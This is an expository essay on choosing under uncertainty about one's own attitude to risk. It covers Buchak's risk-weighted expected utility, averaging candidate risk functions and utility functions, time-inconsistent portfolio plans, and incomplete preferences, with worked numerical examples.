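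A risk function can also explain why someone refuses small bets. For a person with linear utility to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, r(½) only has to be below 0.476. If it is 0.47, he still values the wealth gamble at 112.3, so refusing the small bet doesn't commit him to absurd caution about his savings. He may still be wrong to refuse, because the argument from background risk applies to almost any theory.

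Buchak offers this as an account of how a rational person may choose. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, also describes it as a rival theory of ideal rationality, not a description of behaviour. In Buchak's view, r is neither a belief nor a desire. Someone with r(p) = p² who bets on a fair coin knows the odds are even but still gives the worse result more weight.

### When only the risk function is in doubt

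Suppose the man is sure that his utility is his wealth, and has a credence of 64 percent in r(p) = p and 36 percent in r(p) = p². The average of the two values is

0.64 × 115 + 0.36 × 92.5 = 106.9.

He can also average the risk functions first. The average of r(½) is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, and 70 + 0.41 × 90 is again 106.9. The two methods always give the same result when the candidates share a utility function, because r enters the formula only as a multiplier of fixed utility differences. He should average the functions themselves, not their exponents, because the average exponent of 1.36 gives a different value, 105.1.

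The scale problem doesn't arise here because both candidates value every sure amount at that amount, such as a sure 100 at 100. Rescaling one of them would make them disagree. He accepts the gamble as long as his credence in r(p) = p is above one third.

The shared utility function can be curved. If he is sure that γ = 1 and unsure only about r, the average r gives the gamble a certainty equivalent of 98.2, and he refuses. He would have accepted with either source of caution alone.

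In some medical choices, the candidate risk preferences come close to sharing a utility function. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment shortens the patient's life by two years for certain, and the other has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by 18. The risky treatment loses 1.8 years on average, so a patient with r(p) = p chooses it. With r(p) = p², it is as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain. If the patient has 64 percent credence in the first function and 36 percent in the second, the average of these two losses is 2.4 years, so the patient should choose the certain loss of two years.

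Averaging r does little to moderate the man's choice when he can pick his stake. With linear utility, he should stake everything if r(½) is above one third and nothing if it is below. He should stake 100 under one of his candidates, 0 under the other, and 100 under their average.

### When utility is in doubt too

Most people who are unsure of r will also be unsure of their utility function, and either can produce the same cautious answer. A man with γ = 2.7 and r(p) = p values the wealth gamble at 92.5, and so does a man with straight-line utility and r(p) = p². If someone unsure which of these candidates describes him marks 92.5 on his list of sure amounts, Bayes' rule leaves his credences in the two unchanged. Repeating the question won't help him tell them apart, so he needs questions whose answers would differ between the two candidates.

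| Question | γ = 2.7, r(p) = p | γ = 0, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the wealth gamble | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Best stake out of his 100, if the amount staked either loses 30% or gains 60% | 30 | 0 |
| Heads gives him 160, tails leaves him with 100 | 120.8 | 115.0 |
| Heads gives him 160, tails gives him the wealth gamble | 114.4 | 120.6 |

The stake is the easiest test because a stake of zero is consistent with a risk function but not with any value of γ. The last two rows are a version of the Allais choices, with amounts on the scale of his savings. Under the first candidate, he would keep the 100 whether or not there is a coin toss beforehand. Under the second, he would refuse the gamble when it is offered alone but prefer it when there is already an even chance of 160.

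If he can't tell the candidates apart, he has to combine them, and he now needs a common scale because their utility functions differ. He also can't average the utility functions and the risk functions separately. A man with γ = 2 and r(p) = p values an even chance of 100 or 300 at exactly 150, and so does a man with linear utility and r(p) = p². Suppose he gives these two candidates equal credence and scales their utility functions to have equal marginal utility at 100. If he averages the utility functions, averages the risk functions, and puts the results into Buchak's formula, he values the gamble at 161.8. He would then take it over a sure 155, although both candidates prefer the 155.

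The error comes from multiplying two averages. Each candidate pairs one r with one utility function, and averaging r and the utility function separately mixes the pairs. He gets 150 if he first works out each candidate's value for the gamble and then averages those values, or if he averages the certainty equivalents.

### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, also replaces probabilities with weights. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives the median cash values that people in Kahneman and Tversky's research put on various chances of winning $100.

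| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median cash value | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

People paid more than the average payout for the 5 percent chance and less for the likely wins, as they did with Oprea's lotteries. The pattern reverses with losses. If utility rises in a straight line with money over these sums, the cash values are also the weights, so a 5 percent chance counts as 14 percent and an even chance as 36 percent. But Stefánsson and Bradley point out that we can't tell from such data how much of the pattern comes from attitudes to money and how much from attitudes to chances.

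Averaging works the same way as it does for r. With a weight of 0.36 on the better outcome and straight-line utility, the man values the wealth gamble at 102.4. If he has a 36 percent credence in this candidate and 64 percent in r(p) = p, the average is 110.5. This calculation treats everything above 70 as a gain. Prospect theory handles gains and losses differently, so the value would change if he saw the gamble as losing 30 or gaining 60.

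Before averaging, though, he should ask whether he wants to choose this way. He may feel that 5 percent is "really more like 14" but decide on reflection that this is a mistake, since he already knows the number. In that case he should put the weighting in his error model and leave it out of the average. Whether he counts the weighting as an error makes a substantial difference. Suppose he says the wealth gamble is worth 102.4 to him. If he takes that at face value under expected utility, he will infer a γ of about 1.4. If a weighting error explains the whole gap between 102.4 and the gamble's expected value of 115, his utility is a straight line and the gamble is worth 115 to him.

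The evidence is consistent with the weighting being either a mistake or a real attitude to risk. Oprea found the same pattern when no risk was involved, which suggests a mistake, but many of his participants seem to have misunderstood the task. A decision-maker can reasonably check his own case by telling himself the expected payout and answering again. If his answer moves most of the way towards that payout, his first answer was probably a mistake. If he still wants the safer option and can say why, he has some reason to treat the weighting as his own attitude.

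### Attitudes to chances as desires

Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that attitudes to risk are not attitudes to money, but they think these attitudes are desires, which she denies. A cautious person hedges and turns down bets to try to arrange the world so that he is safe whatever happens. Trying to make the world fit an attitude is the usual mark of a desire, and Buchak accepts that description of desire.

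In their theory, a person has desires about chances as well as about outcomes. He can value an even chance of $100 at less than half the value of $100 because he dislikes such chances. His attitude can also differ between goods. For example, a professional gambler may be neutral about money in the casino and extremely careful with his health. The man should therefore be wary of applying an r from one part of his life to another.

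For the wealth gamble with known odds, the calculation can stay the same. If both candidates agree on the value of sure amounts and differ only in how they value an even chance, the average is still 106.9. The theories differ when the chances are unknown. Compare a bet on a fair coin with a bet on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when you don't know which. Most people would pay more for the first bet. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value, because the probability of winning is one half in each case.

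Stefánsson and Bradley can explain the preference for the fair coin. The second coin gives the person either certainty of winning the prize or no chance at all. If he values certainty at 1, no chance at 0 and a half chance at 0.6, he values the fair coin at 0.6 and the second coin at 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. He can still be cautious about money. For example, if he values half the prize for sure at 0.7, he prefers it to the fair coin.

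This gives the man another test. In their theory, a person with straight-line utility who values an even chance of 70 or 160 at only 92.5 should prefer the trick coin, because it gives him a sure 70 or a sure 160, worth 115 on average. If he prefers the fair coin, that is evidence against this candidate and makes curved utility for wealth a more likely source of his caution.

The theory requires giving up what Stefánsson and Bradley call chance neutrality, the idea that the chance of an outcome stops mattering once you know whether it happened. They think denying it is a matter of values, not an inconsistency. That is plausible when people draw lots for a scarce medicine, since the losers at least had a fair chance. It is harder to see why a man who ended up with 160 should care what his chance of getting it was.

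### Pettigrew's case for expected utility

Pettigrew (2015) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, so nobody needs a risk function. Buchak sets out his method and replies to it in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

The method treats the chosen option as part of the outcome, so "ending up with 70 by taking the wealth gamble" gets a different utility from simply having 70. With r(p) = p², the worse result contributes 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 to the gamble's value. Its probability is one half, so its new utility is 52.5 / 0.5 = 105. The better result contributes 0.25 × 160 = 40, so its new utility is 40 / 0.5 = 80. The ordinary average of 105 and 80 is 92.5, which matches the gamble's original value of 52.5 + 40.

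Buchak grants that this solves a problem she had thought insoluble. Earlier methods gave inconsistent utilities when two outcomes were equally good. But the new utilities are hard to interpret, because they don't record which result the man would rather have. The result with an original utility of 70 gets a higher new utility than the result with 160. If he first subtracts 70 from all his original utilities, which changes none of his preferences, the new utilities are 0 and 45, and the order is reversed. He also has to know r to calculate them, so the method doesn't reduce any uncertainty he has about r.

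A more modest redescription can be useful. Someone who picks option C and wins nothing has given up a certain million, and may feel much worse than someone who picks A and wins nothing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that we shouldn't assume a list of material goods correctly describes an outcome. If the man fears regret, he can count it as part of the outcome and keep expected utility. He can also check whether regret is enough to explain his caution. With straight-line utility, he would value the wealth gamble at 92.5 only if ending up with 70 by his own choice were as bad as simply having 25. If that seems like far too much regret, something else is making him cautious.

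Pettigrew's other argument concerns accuracy. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) argues that the preferences of someone who violates expected utility theory don't match her estimates of what her options are worth. Suppose two wealth gambles depend on the same toss of a fair coin. One pays 160 on heads and 70 on tails, and the other pays the reverse. A person with r(p) = p values each at 115, and a person with r(p) = p² values each at 92.5. However the coin lands, one gamble pays 70 and the other 160, so the squared errors add up to 4,050 for the first person and about 5,063 for the second. The second person's estimates are therefore certain to be less accurate overall.

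Buchak replies that the value of an option is a guide to choosing and not a forecast of how it will turn out. Someone who cares more about bad results will also care more about errors in bad states, so she has no reason to add up squared errors as if they all mattered equally. The cautious person in this example doesn't choose anything that is sure to leave her worse off. Buchak does admit that people who follow her theory can't be seen as trying to estimate the values of their options accurately in the ordinary sense.

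This reply seems enough to keep r among the candidates, because the accuracy argument has force only for someone who already treats all errors alike. But a man who finds Pettigrew convincing has a reason to give less weight to r(p) = p², even if it describes his behaviour perfectly. He is then unsure which attitude is reasonable.

### What conflicts when candidates disagree about r

Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) shows that when we choose for several people with different attitudes to risk, we must sometimes pick either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse. For example, the wealth gamble could involve two people with linear utility, one risk-neutral, with r(p) = p, and the other cautious, with r(p) = p².

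| Plan | Heads: neutral person | Heads: cautious person | Tails: neutral person | Tails: cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Second | 101 | 161 | 101 | 71 |

The first plan gives the gamble to the person who likes it. Both people prefer this plan to the second. The neutral person values the two plans at 115 and 101, and the cautious person values them at 100 and 93.5. But the second plan produces a higher total either way, 262 instead of 260 on heads and 172 instead of 170 on tails. Anyone who judges results by their total therefore knows in advance that the second plan will turn out better.

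Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, distinguishes two ways of combining people's risk attitudes, one for each side of the dilemma. The first forms a collective risk function and applies it to total welfare. If that function is the average of the two people's functions, the first plan is worth 203.75 and the second 205.75, so the second ranks higher. The other method adds up what each plan is worth to each person, which gives 215 for the first plan and 194.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, links following unanimous preferences to respecting people's autonomy, and notes that the conflict gets worse if people may depart from expected utility in different ways.

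Unlike the preferences of two people, the man's candidates all apply to the same bank balance. If one option leaves him richer than another however the coin lands, every candidate ranks it higher. He can therefore average the candidates' values for his financial options without ever choosing one that is sure to leave him poorer than another would.

The dilemma returns if his candidates also disagree about what is worth having. Suppose he is choosing between two jobs and gives equal credence to two candidates. One is neutral about risk and cares only about pay, and the other is cautious and cares only about free time. The neutral person's numbers in the table now represent pay, and the cautious person's represent free time. Both candidates prefer the first job. But if he learned how the coin had landed, the average-utility rule would favour the second job either way.

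In this case he has good reason to take the first job, because he prefers it whichever candidate is right. The second is "sure to be better" only by an average that conflicts with both candidates. The argument is weaker if he has no settled attitude, because the average is then the closest thing he has to a view of his own. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* offers a solution for groups, based on the complaints people could make about a choice. This is hard to apply to one man, since at most one of the attitudes is his.

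Another possibility is to act on the more cautious attitude. Mogensen reports that Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know. She puts the limit of reasonable caution near the point where the worse half of the outcomes counts five times as much as the better half. At that limit, the wealth gamble is worth 85, and he refuses it.

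*What we together risk* (2021) uses three cases to test when caution should win. Two climbers agree about the odds and the value of reaching a summit in bad weather, but only one wants to go on. If he had to decide for both, he should turn back. A couple who disagree about moving from Bristol to Paris may move or stay, since the worst that can happen is a less enjoyable life. The difference seems to be that someone could get hurt on the mountain. But when 4.5 million people want to replace coal plants with nuclear ones and half a million people who are more cautious don't, building the nuclear plants seems acceptable, although an accident would cause grave harm.

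These are one philosopher's intuitions about groups, and the post finds no theory that fits all three. But they suggest that the man should ask what having 70 would mean for him. If he would lose his home, he has a reason to give the cautious risk function more than its 36 percent share. If he would only have to postpone some plans, he has much less reason to depart from the average.

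## Plans that run over many years

The wealth gamble ends when the coin lands, but a pension or a share portfolio runs for decades, and its owner can change his mind at any point. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but the owner will want to abandon it later even if nothing unexpected happens. The average-certainty-equivalent rule produces such plans, but the average-utility rule with fixed weights does not.

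### Why one average is consistent and the other is not

A plan's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities at any later date, weighted by the probability of each situation the person may be in by then. So a change that will look like an improvement later also looks like one now, and the best plan today already includes it. The average-utility rule keeps this property as long as the weights it gives to the possible utility functions stay fixed, because it then amounts to using a single utility function.

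Chen, Guan and Liang (2024), in *Equilibrium portfolio selection under beliefs-dependent utilities*, compare the two rules for an investor whose attitude to risk depends on the state of the market. Maximising his average utility is time-consistent, but maximising his average certainty equivalent is not, because converting each expected utility back into money is nonlinear.

Suppose a safe asset pays no interest and shares return 4 percent a year, with a volatility of 20 percent. The man has 100 and keeps 60 percent of it in shares.

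| Length of plan | Certainty equivalent if γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent if γ = 3 | Weight of γ = 1 in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 101.7 | 100.2 | 64% |
| 10 years | 118.3 | 102.4 | 67% |
| 20 years | 139.9 | 104.9 | 70% |

The plan is worth more under the bolder candidate, γ = 1, and the gap grows with the length of the plan. Over 20 years, a 1 percent improvement is worth 1.40 if γ = 1 and 1.05 if γ = 3. The man therefore chooses as if his credence in γ = 1 were 70 percent. As the end of the plan approaches, that figure falls back towards 64 percent and he wants fewer shares, although he has learned nothing about himself or the market.

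Balter and Schweizer show that a second-order aversion of 1, which means averaging the logarithms of the certainty equivalents, removes this effect in their investment model. A 1 percent improvement then counts the same under every candidate, however long the plan.

Logarithms do not fix every case, though. In the earlier example with a coin toss before the wealth gamble, the man still changes his mind when tails comes up. Before the toss, he values keeping the 100 at 124.1 and taking the gamble at 123.1, so he plans to keep it. After tails, he values the gamble at 100.1 and accepts it.

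### A plan that no later self wants to change

Someone who foresees the problem has three options. They can bind themselves to today's best plan, for example by locking their money into a fund with a fixed share of stocks. They can make a new plan whenever they like, knowing they will not keep to it. Or they can look for a plan they will be willing to follow at every stage. Liang, Wang and Xia (2024), in *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, trace the third approach to the economist Robert Strotz's work in 1955.

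Economists call a plan an equilibrium if a person can never do better by changing his share of stocks for a very short time, assuming his later selves will follow the plan. They use the term because choosing a plan resembles a game between his present and future selves.

*Equilibrium investment with random risk aversion* (Desmettre and Steffensen, 2023) applies this idea to an investor who averages certainty equivalents. With power utility, the share of stocks in the paper's numerical example does not depend on wealth and falls over time. With exponential utility, the investor uses the average of his candidate values of absolute risk aversion.

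For power utility, they described the solution with a system of differential equations but did not prove that the system has exactly one solution. Liang and colleagues proved this under certain conditions. Cheng and colleagues then found a closed form for every equilibrium in which the share the investor holds in stocks at each date is fixed in advance.

The closed form builds on a standard result by the economist Robert Merton. An investor who knows his γ should hold a constant share of stocks equal to the excess return divided by γ times the squared volatility. An investor who is unsure should use the same formula with an effective γ, which is a weighted average of his candidates. Each candidate's weight is his credence in it multiplied by

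e^(−γv/2),

where v is the variance that the plan will still add to the logarithm of his wealth. The more risk lies ahead, the less weight the cautious candidates get. Since v depends on the plan and the plan depends on v, the two have to be solved together, which Cheng and colleagues do by working backwards from the final date, where v is zero.

### A 20-year example

Suppose an investor considers a continuous range of candidate values of γ instead of two. His credences follow a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 2, which has a mean of 3. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that γ is below 1 and an 11 percent chance that it is above 6. Shares have an excess return of 6 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and he will invest for 20 years.

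For a gamma distribution with shape α and scale β, the formula is

share of stocks = (excess return / volatility²) / (αβ − Λ/(2α)).

Here Λ measures the investment opportunities still to come. It is the squared ratio of excess return to volatility, summed over the remaining years. In this example, Λ is 0.09 for each year left, or 1.8 at the start. The effective γ at the start is 3 − 1.8/3 = 2.4, and the share in stocks is 1.5/2.4 = 62.5 percent. At the end, Λ is zero, the effective γ is 3 and the share is 50 percent.

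| Years left | Best fixed share, chosen afresh | Equilibrium plan | Investor sure that γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 15 | 61% | 58.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 56% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 53% | 52.6% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second column gives the share he would choose if he could commit to it for all remaining years, without borrowing. At the start he would commit to 69 percent, but ten years later he would want 56 percent. The equilibrium plan starts below 69 percent because he knows his later selves will take less risk. With less risk ahead, the cautious candidates keep more of their weight today.

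The inconsistency lowers his average certainty equivalent only slightly. If he starts with 100 and invests for 20 years, the average is 141.0 when he commits to 69 percent, 139.8 under the equilibrium plan, and 138.6 when he holds 50 percent throughout. An investor who ignored the problem and used his average γ would hold 50 percent, and by this measure he would give up less than 2 percent of his wealth.

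### Long horizons and the boldest candidate

Cheng and colleagues also prove that as the sum of future opportunities shrinks to zero, the share of stocks approaches that of someone with the average γ. As the sum grows, the share rises towards that of someone with the lowest γ on the list. With the man's two candidate values of γ and an excess return of 4 percent, these limits are 58 and 100 percent. His share rises slowly as the time left increases, and is 63 percent with 20 years left and 72 percent with 50.

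The gamma distribution includes values of γ arbitrarily close to zero, so the share has no upper limit. Extending the horizon in the 20-year example to 50 years would raise the starting share to 100 percent, and with 100 years no equilibrium of this kind exists. Liang and colleagues show that limits on what the investor may hold, such as a ban on borrowing, can restore a unique solution. But a plan that depends this heavily on candidates near γ = 0 is justified only if the investor has good reasons for including them.

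Later opportunities also affect what he should do now. Suppose the excess return will be 6 percent for ten years and 12 percent for the next ten, instead of 6 percent throughout. The sum of opportunities rises from 1.8 to 4.5, and his starting share rises from 62.5 to 100 percent, although the first decade is unchanged. Under Merton's formula, an investor who knew his γ would not change his share until the second decade began.

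This is hard to justify as a response to uncertainty about one's own risk preferences. Better returns in 2040 are not evidence that a person is more willing to take risks in 2030. They matter here only because they raise the certainty equivalents of the bolder candidate preferences, and the rule measures gains in money. For long plans, that is a good reason to average the logarithms of the certainty equivalents instead.

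### When more cautious candidates lead to more risk

Moving probability to more cautious candidates does not always make an investor take less risk. Cheng and colleagues give a counterexample in which two investors each have a 90 percent credence in γ = 1. The first gives the other 10 percent to γ = 3 and the second gives it to γ = 2. Shares have an excess return of 0.4 times their volatility, and the horizon is 20 years.

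The first investor takes less risk than the second near the end, as expected, but more when over about 12 years remain. At the start, the annual volatility of his wealth is 39.5 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for the second investor.

This happens because a very risky plan is worth so little to someone with γ = 3 that this candidate almost drops out of the first investor's average. Its weight falls from 10 percent to 0.7 percent, while the weight of γ = 2 in the second investor's average falls only to 2.6 percent. The first investor's effective γ is 1.014 and the second's is 1.026. The difference is tiny, but the investor who included the more cautious candidate ends up slightly less cautious. Adding an extreme candidate to the list to be safe may therefore not make an investor's plan any safer when the horizon is long.

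Cheng and colleagues found that a condition called the reverse hazard rate order rules out the reversal. It compares two sets of credences after removing all candidates for γ above a cut-off. One set is more cautious in this sense if its remaining credences are at least as cautious as the other's at every cut-off. The counterexample does not meet this condition at a cut-off of 2, because the first investor has only γ = 1 left while the second still has some credence in γ = 2.

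The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The man meets it if he keeps the same list of candidates and moves credence from γ = 1 to γ = 3. So does anyone who updates by Bayes' rule on an answer that becomes more likely as γ rises. Someone who replaces one candidate with a more extreme one, however, may fail to meet it.

If the investor's credence extends to arbitrarily high values of γ and falls off slowly enough as γ rises, his average γ is infinite, even though every candidate is finite. Holding no stocks is then always an equilibrium, because if he expects to take no risk later, nothing reduces the weight of the extreme candidates today, so he takes no risk today either.

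That is the only equilibrium of this kind for some of these distributions, but others have infinitely many, in which he holds stocks until some date and none afterwards. Each is an equilibrium because he expects his later selves to stop at that date. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the highest value at the outset. When such an equilibrium exists, it is unique and at least as good as the others at every later date. A person who lists a handful of candidates will never face this problem, but his share of stocks in the last few years still depends on his average γ, and so on the highest values he lists.

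### Attitudes that change with the market

In these plans the investor has one γ that he never learns. Chen and colleagues instead let his γ depend on the market when he needs the money, with a lower value if it is rising (a bull market) and a higher one if it is falling (a bear market). His equilibrium share in stocks always lies between the shares he would hold if he were sure of either value. In their numerical example, he holds more stocks in a bull market, and his share rises over time if the bull market lasts, because there is less time for the market to turn and he becomes surer that he will end up with the lower γ. In a bear market his share falls over time for the same reason.

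De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues (2025) go further and let γ change continuously. They judge the result using only the γ the investor has when the plan ends, and they average the logarithms of the certainty equivalents. If changes in her γ are unrelated to the market, she follows Merton's formula with the γ she expects to have at the end.

Suppose her γ is now 2, and shares have an excess return of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. If she expected no change in her γ, she would hold 62.5 percent in shares. If her γ tends to rise by about 2 percent a year, she expects it to be 2.46 in ten years and should start with 51 percent in shares, then raise this to 62.5 percent by the end if her γ is still 2. If it tends to fall by 2 percent a year, she expects it to be 1.65 in ten years and should start with 76 percent.

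When her attitude to risk moves with the market, the formula has a second term, which De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues call a preference-hedging demand. Shares can then partly insure her against changes in that attitude. In the cases they plot, this term raises the proportion she holds in shares, slightly if her γ tends to rise and more if it tends to fall. But those cases assume that she becomes more cautious when share prices rise. Many people seem to become more cautious when prices crash, so the plotted results are a poor guide for them.

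### What it is worth to know your own attitude

All of these plans leave out the possibility that a person will find out more about a fixed but hidden attitude. For the wealth gamble, it is easy to work out what that would be worth. If the man had to decide now, he would accept, and the average certainty equivalent would be 100.4. If he could learn his γ first, he would accept if it were 1 and refuse if it were 3:

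0.64 × 105.8 + 0.36 × 100 = 103.7.

Learning his γ helps him only if he would otherwise have accepted by mistake, which has a 36 percent chance. After accounting for how the fee itself would reduce his wealth, he should pay up to about 3.2 thousand to learn his γ before choosing.

He can't buy that knowledge, but weaker evidence also has value. With the error rates assumed earlier, one more choice between the gamble and a sure 92.6 would raise the average to 101.3. An honest answer to one well-chosen question is therefore worth about a thousand, if his errors are independent.

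Learning γ is worth more when more decisions depend on it. Suppose he will face five gambles in a row, each with an even chance of losing 30 percent or gaining 60 percent of his wealth at the time. If he doesn't know his γ, his best plan is to accept all five, which is worth 107.1. If he knew it from the start, his best plan would be worth 121.0 on average, so learning it is now worth 13.9 instead of 3.3.

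In the 20-year example, an investor who learned his γ at the outset and could not borrow would have an average certainty equivalent of about 169, compared with 139.8 under the equilibrium plan. Much of the gain comes from the 32 percent chance that his γ is below 1.5, in which case he should put everything in shares. The estimate of 169 assumes he learns his γ exactly, which he will not. Still, he could gain far more by learning about himself than the 1.2 from committing to today's best plan.

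If a person uses average certainty equivalents, learning which candidate risk preference is right can never lower the average, because he can then do whatever is best under that candidate. News about the world can lower it. In the coin-toss example, the man who sees tails takes a gamble that he had good reason, by his own rule, to plan against. Someone who uses this rule should therefore welcome information about himself, but may sometimes prefer to settle a decision before he learns how the world has turned out.

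### Trials and flexibility

If the man can choose his stake, he can test himself with a smaller gamble first. Staking 27, the amount he would risk if he were sure that γ = 3, is worth 103.3 to him if γ = 1 and 101.9 if γ = 3, so it is better than staying out in either case. If it goes badly, he loses about 8 thousand.

A person who stakes money to test his attitude to risk should decide beforehand what would count as evidence. He learns little from a win, because he already knew he would like winning. If he loses, his distress in the first week may be a passing mood, so he should ask himself again after a month or two. A trial can also change the attitude it is supposed to reveal. Some trials are hard to reverse in practice. For example, a person who leaves a secure job to try self-employment may not get the job back.

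Keeping options open has value even without a trial. In a 1979 paper on the preference for flexibility, the economist David Kreps studied choices in which a person picks a menu now and an item from it later, as when someone books a restaurant before knowing what he will feel like eating. Someone who is sure of his future tastes values a menu only for its best item, but someone who is unsure may strictly prefer a menu with both steak and chicken to a menu with either alone.

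Kreps imposed two conditions on how a person ranks menus. A longer menu is never worse than a shorter one it contains. If adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer menu that contains it brings none either. Kreps proved that anyone who meets both conditions ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the utility of its best item under each taste.

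The man's menus fit this pattern. A menu with only the sure 100 is worth 100 to him, one with only the gamble is worth 100.4, and one with both is worth 103.7 if he can choose after he learns his γ. An offer that stays open for a year is therefore better for him than one that expires today, if he expects to know more about his γ by then. But we could not infer his credences from his choices between menus, because the problem of the common scale applies here too.

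Kreps's first condition fails when plans are time-inconsistent. Before the coin toss, the man would rather have only the sure 100 after tails than a choice between the 100 and the gamble, because he knows he would choose the gamble. So flexibility helps him if he expects to learn about himself, but can hurt him if he expects only that his way of combining the candidates will give a different answer later. A saver who wants to act on what he learns while avoiding this harm could fix his share of stocks for several years at a time and change it only for reasons he has written down in advance, such as new evidence about his attitude to risk.

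### Choosing for a later self

Sometimes a person knows his present attitude to risk and can predict that it will change. Suppose the man is sure that his γ is 1 today and will be 3 in twenty years, when the result of the wealth gamble arrives. More evidence about his preferences will not help him, because he is already sure of them. He has to decide whether his present or future attitude should count.

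De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues evaluate final wealth by the person's risk attitude at the end of the plan. There is a good case for this, since the older man will have to live on the 70 or 160. On this view he should refuse. But he may think that his caution at 65 will be excessive, and that the attitude of his younger self, who earned the money, should count too.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person whose values change over time should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. One of his examples is a woman deciding whether to train as a police officer or a conservation officer, who expects each job to change what she values. The calculation looks like the average-utility rule, but the weights express how much each self's values should matter to her now. They are not credences, and no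 questionnaire can measure them.

Averaging the selves' utilities requires a common scale, just as averaging candidates does. If a little extra money at a wealth of 100 is worth the same to both selves, the man should accept the gamble only if his present self has more than about 66 percent of the weight. If he averages certainty equivalents instead, the threshold is 61.5 percent. With equal weights, he should refuse under either method.

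The weights a person gives to his selves at different ages also need to stay the same over time. If he always gives the most weight to whichever self is making the decision, his averaged utility function will change every year, and he will keep abandoning his plans. If he expects to grow more cautious, he can avoid some of this by deciding now how much his later attitude should count and reducing his share of stocks on a schedule that reflects that weight.

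## When averaging is the wrong response

The man's credences of 64 and 36 percent make sense if one of the two attitudes is his and he does not know which. They fit badly if he has no settled attitude, or if he knows his attitude but doubts whether it is reasonable. They can also mislead him if he has one steady attitude but answers questions about it carelessly, because his inconsistent answers suggest more uncertainty than he should have.

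### Preferences with gaps

If the man has no settled attitude, his preferences are incomplete, so he may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If he were indifferent between keeping 100 and taking the wealth gamble, he would prefer a sure 101 to the gamble. If he instead has no preference between them, he may still have none when the sure amount rises to 101, even though he prefers 101 to 100.

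John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form, conceded in 1944 that one may doubt whether people can always decide between two options. They thought that a theory without this assumption would need several utilities for each outcome, but they did not work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did so in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and drop completeness. Their theorem, which covers money within any fixed range, is that a person meets these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

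A is at least as good as B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in U.

One option is therefore better only if no function in the set ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This comparison needs no weights or common scale because it never adds one function's utilities to another's. If the set contains γ = 1 and γ = 3, the man has no preference between the wealth gamble and any sure sum from 90.7 to 105.8, as calculated earlier.

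A man can't describe his indecision by the two extreme functions in his set alone, because those in between can affect whether he has a preference. In an earlier example, a 72 percent chance of 50, otherwise 400, was better than a 12 percent chance of 20, otherwise 100, under both γ = 1 and γ = 3. A man with only those two functions prefers the first gamble. If he adds γ = 2, under which the first is worth 66.2 and the second 67.6, he no longer has a preference.

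An earlier draft of the paper, under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), also shows that different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For instance, adding a weighted sum of two functions already in the set doesn't change the preferences it represents. So a person's preferences don't fix a unique list of candidates, let alone a credence in each.

What both candidates agree on can still be useful by itself. If the man can choose his stake, he can rule out any stake below 27 (the best for γ = 3) or above 83 (the best for γ = 1) without deciding how risk-averse he is. Under both candidates, any stake below 27 is worse than 27, and any stake above 83 is worse than 83.

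### Evidence that people are undecided

In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) let people say that they were unsure. They analysed the answers of 79 participants at the University of Nottingham, who filled in a table for each of several lotteries. Each row compared the lottery with a sure sum, which rose by 50 pence per row. For each row, participants reported whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. They also had to mark one switching point per table, which determined what they would receive if the experimenters picked that table for payment.

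On average, 87 percent of participants were unsure over some range of sums. The range covered about 15 percent of the difference between the best and worst payouts when one outcome was nearly certain, and about 25 percent when the outcome was most uncertain. For the wealth gamble, the man's two certainty equivalents are 15.1 apart, or 17 percent of the difference between 70 and 160. Indecision of that size would be quite ordinary, though the experiment's largest prize was only £40.

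When participants valued 14 lotteries a second time, the average width of their ranges changed by about half of one percent. Practice should have narrowed the ranges if participants were unsure merely because the task was new. People with wider ranges also moved their switching points more between the two occasions, even after Cubitt and colleagues allowed for differences between the lotteries. But the width of the ranges explained little of people's violations of expected utility theory, so indecision does not seem to be the main cause of these violations.

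The design's weak point is that participants earned nothing for reporting doubt accurately. A participant trying to be helpful might tick "not sure" in a few rows just because the form offers that option. The steady relation between the width of the range and the spread of the payouts makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, studied what people do rather than what they report. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries and repeated each question several times. In one part of the experiment, other questions separated the repetitions. In a later part, they told participants in advance that they would ask the same question three times in a row. They paid for only one round, so participants could not build a portfolio by varying their answers.

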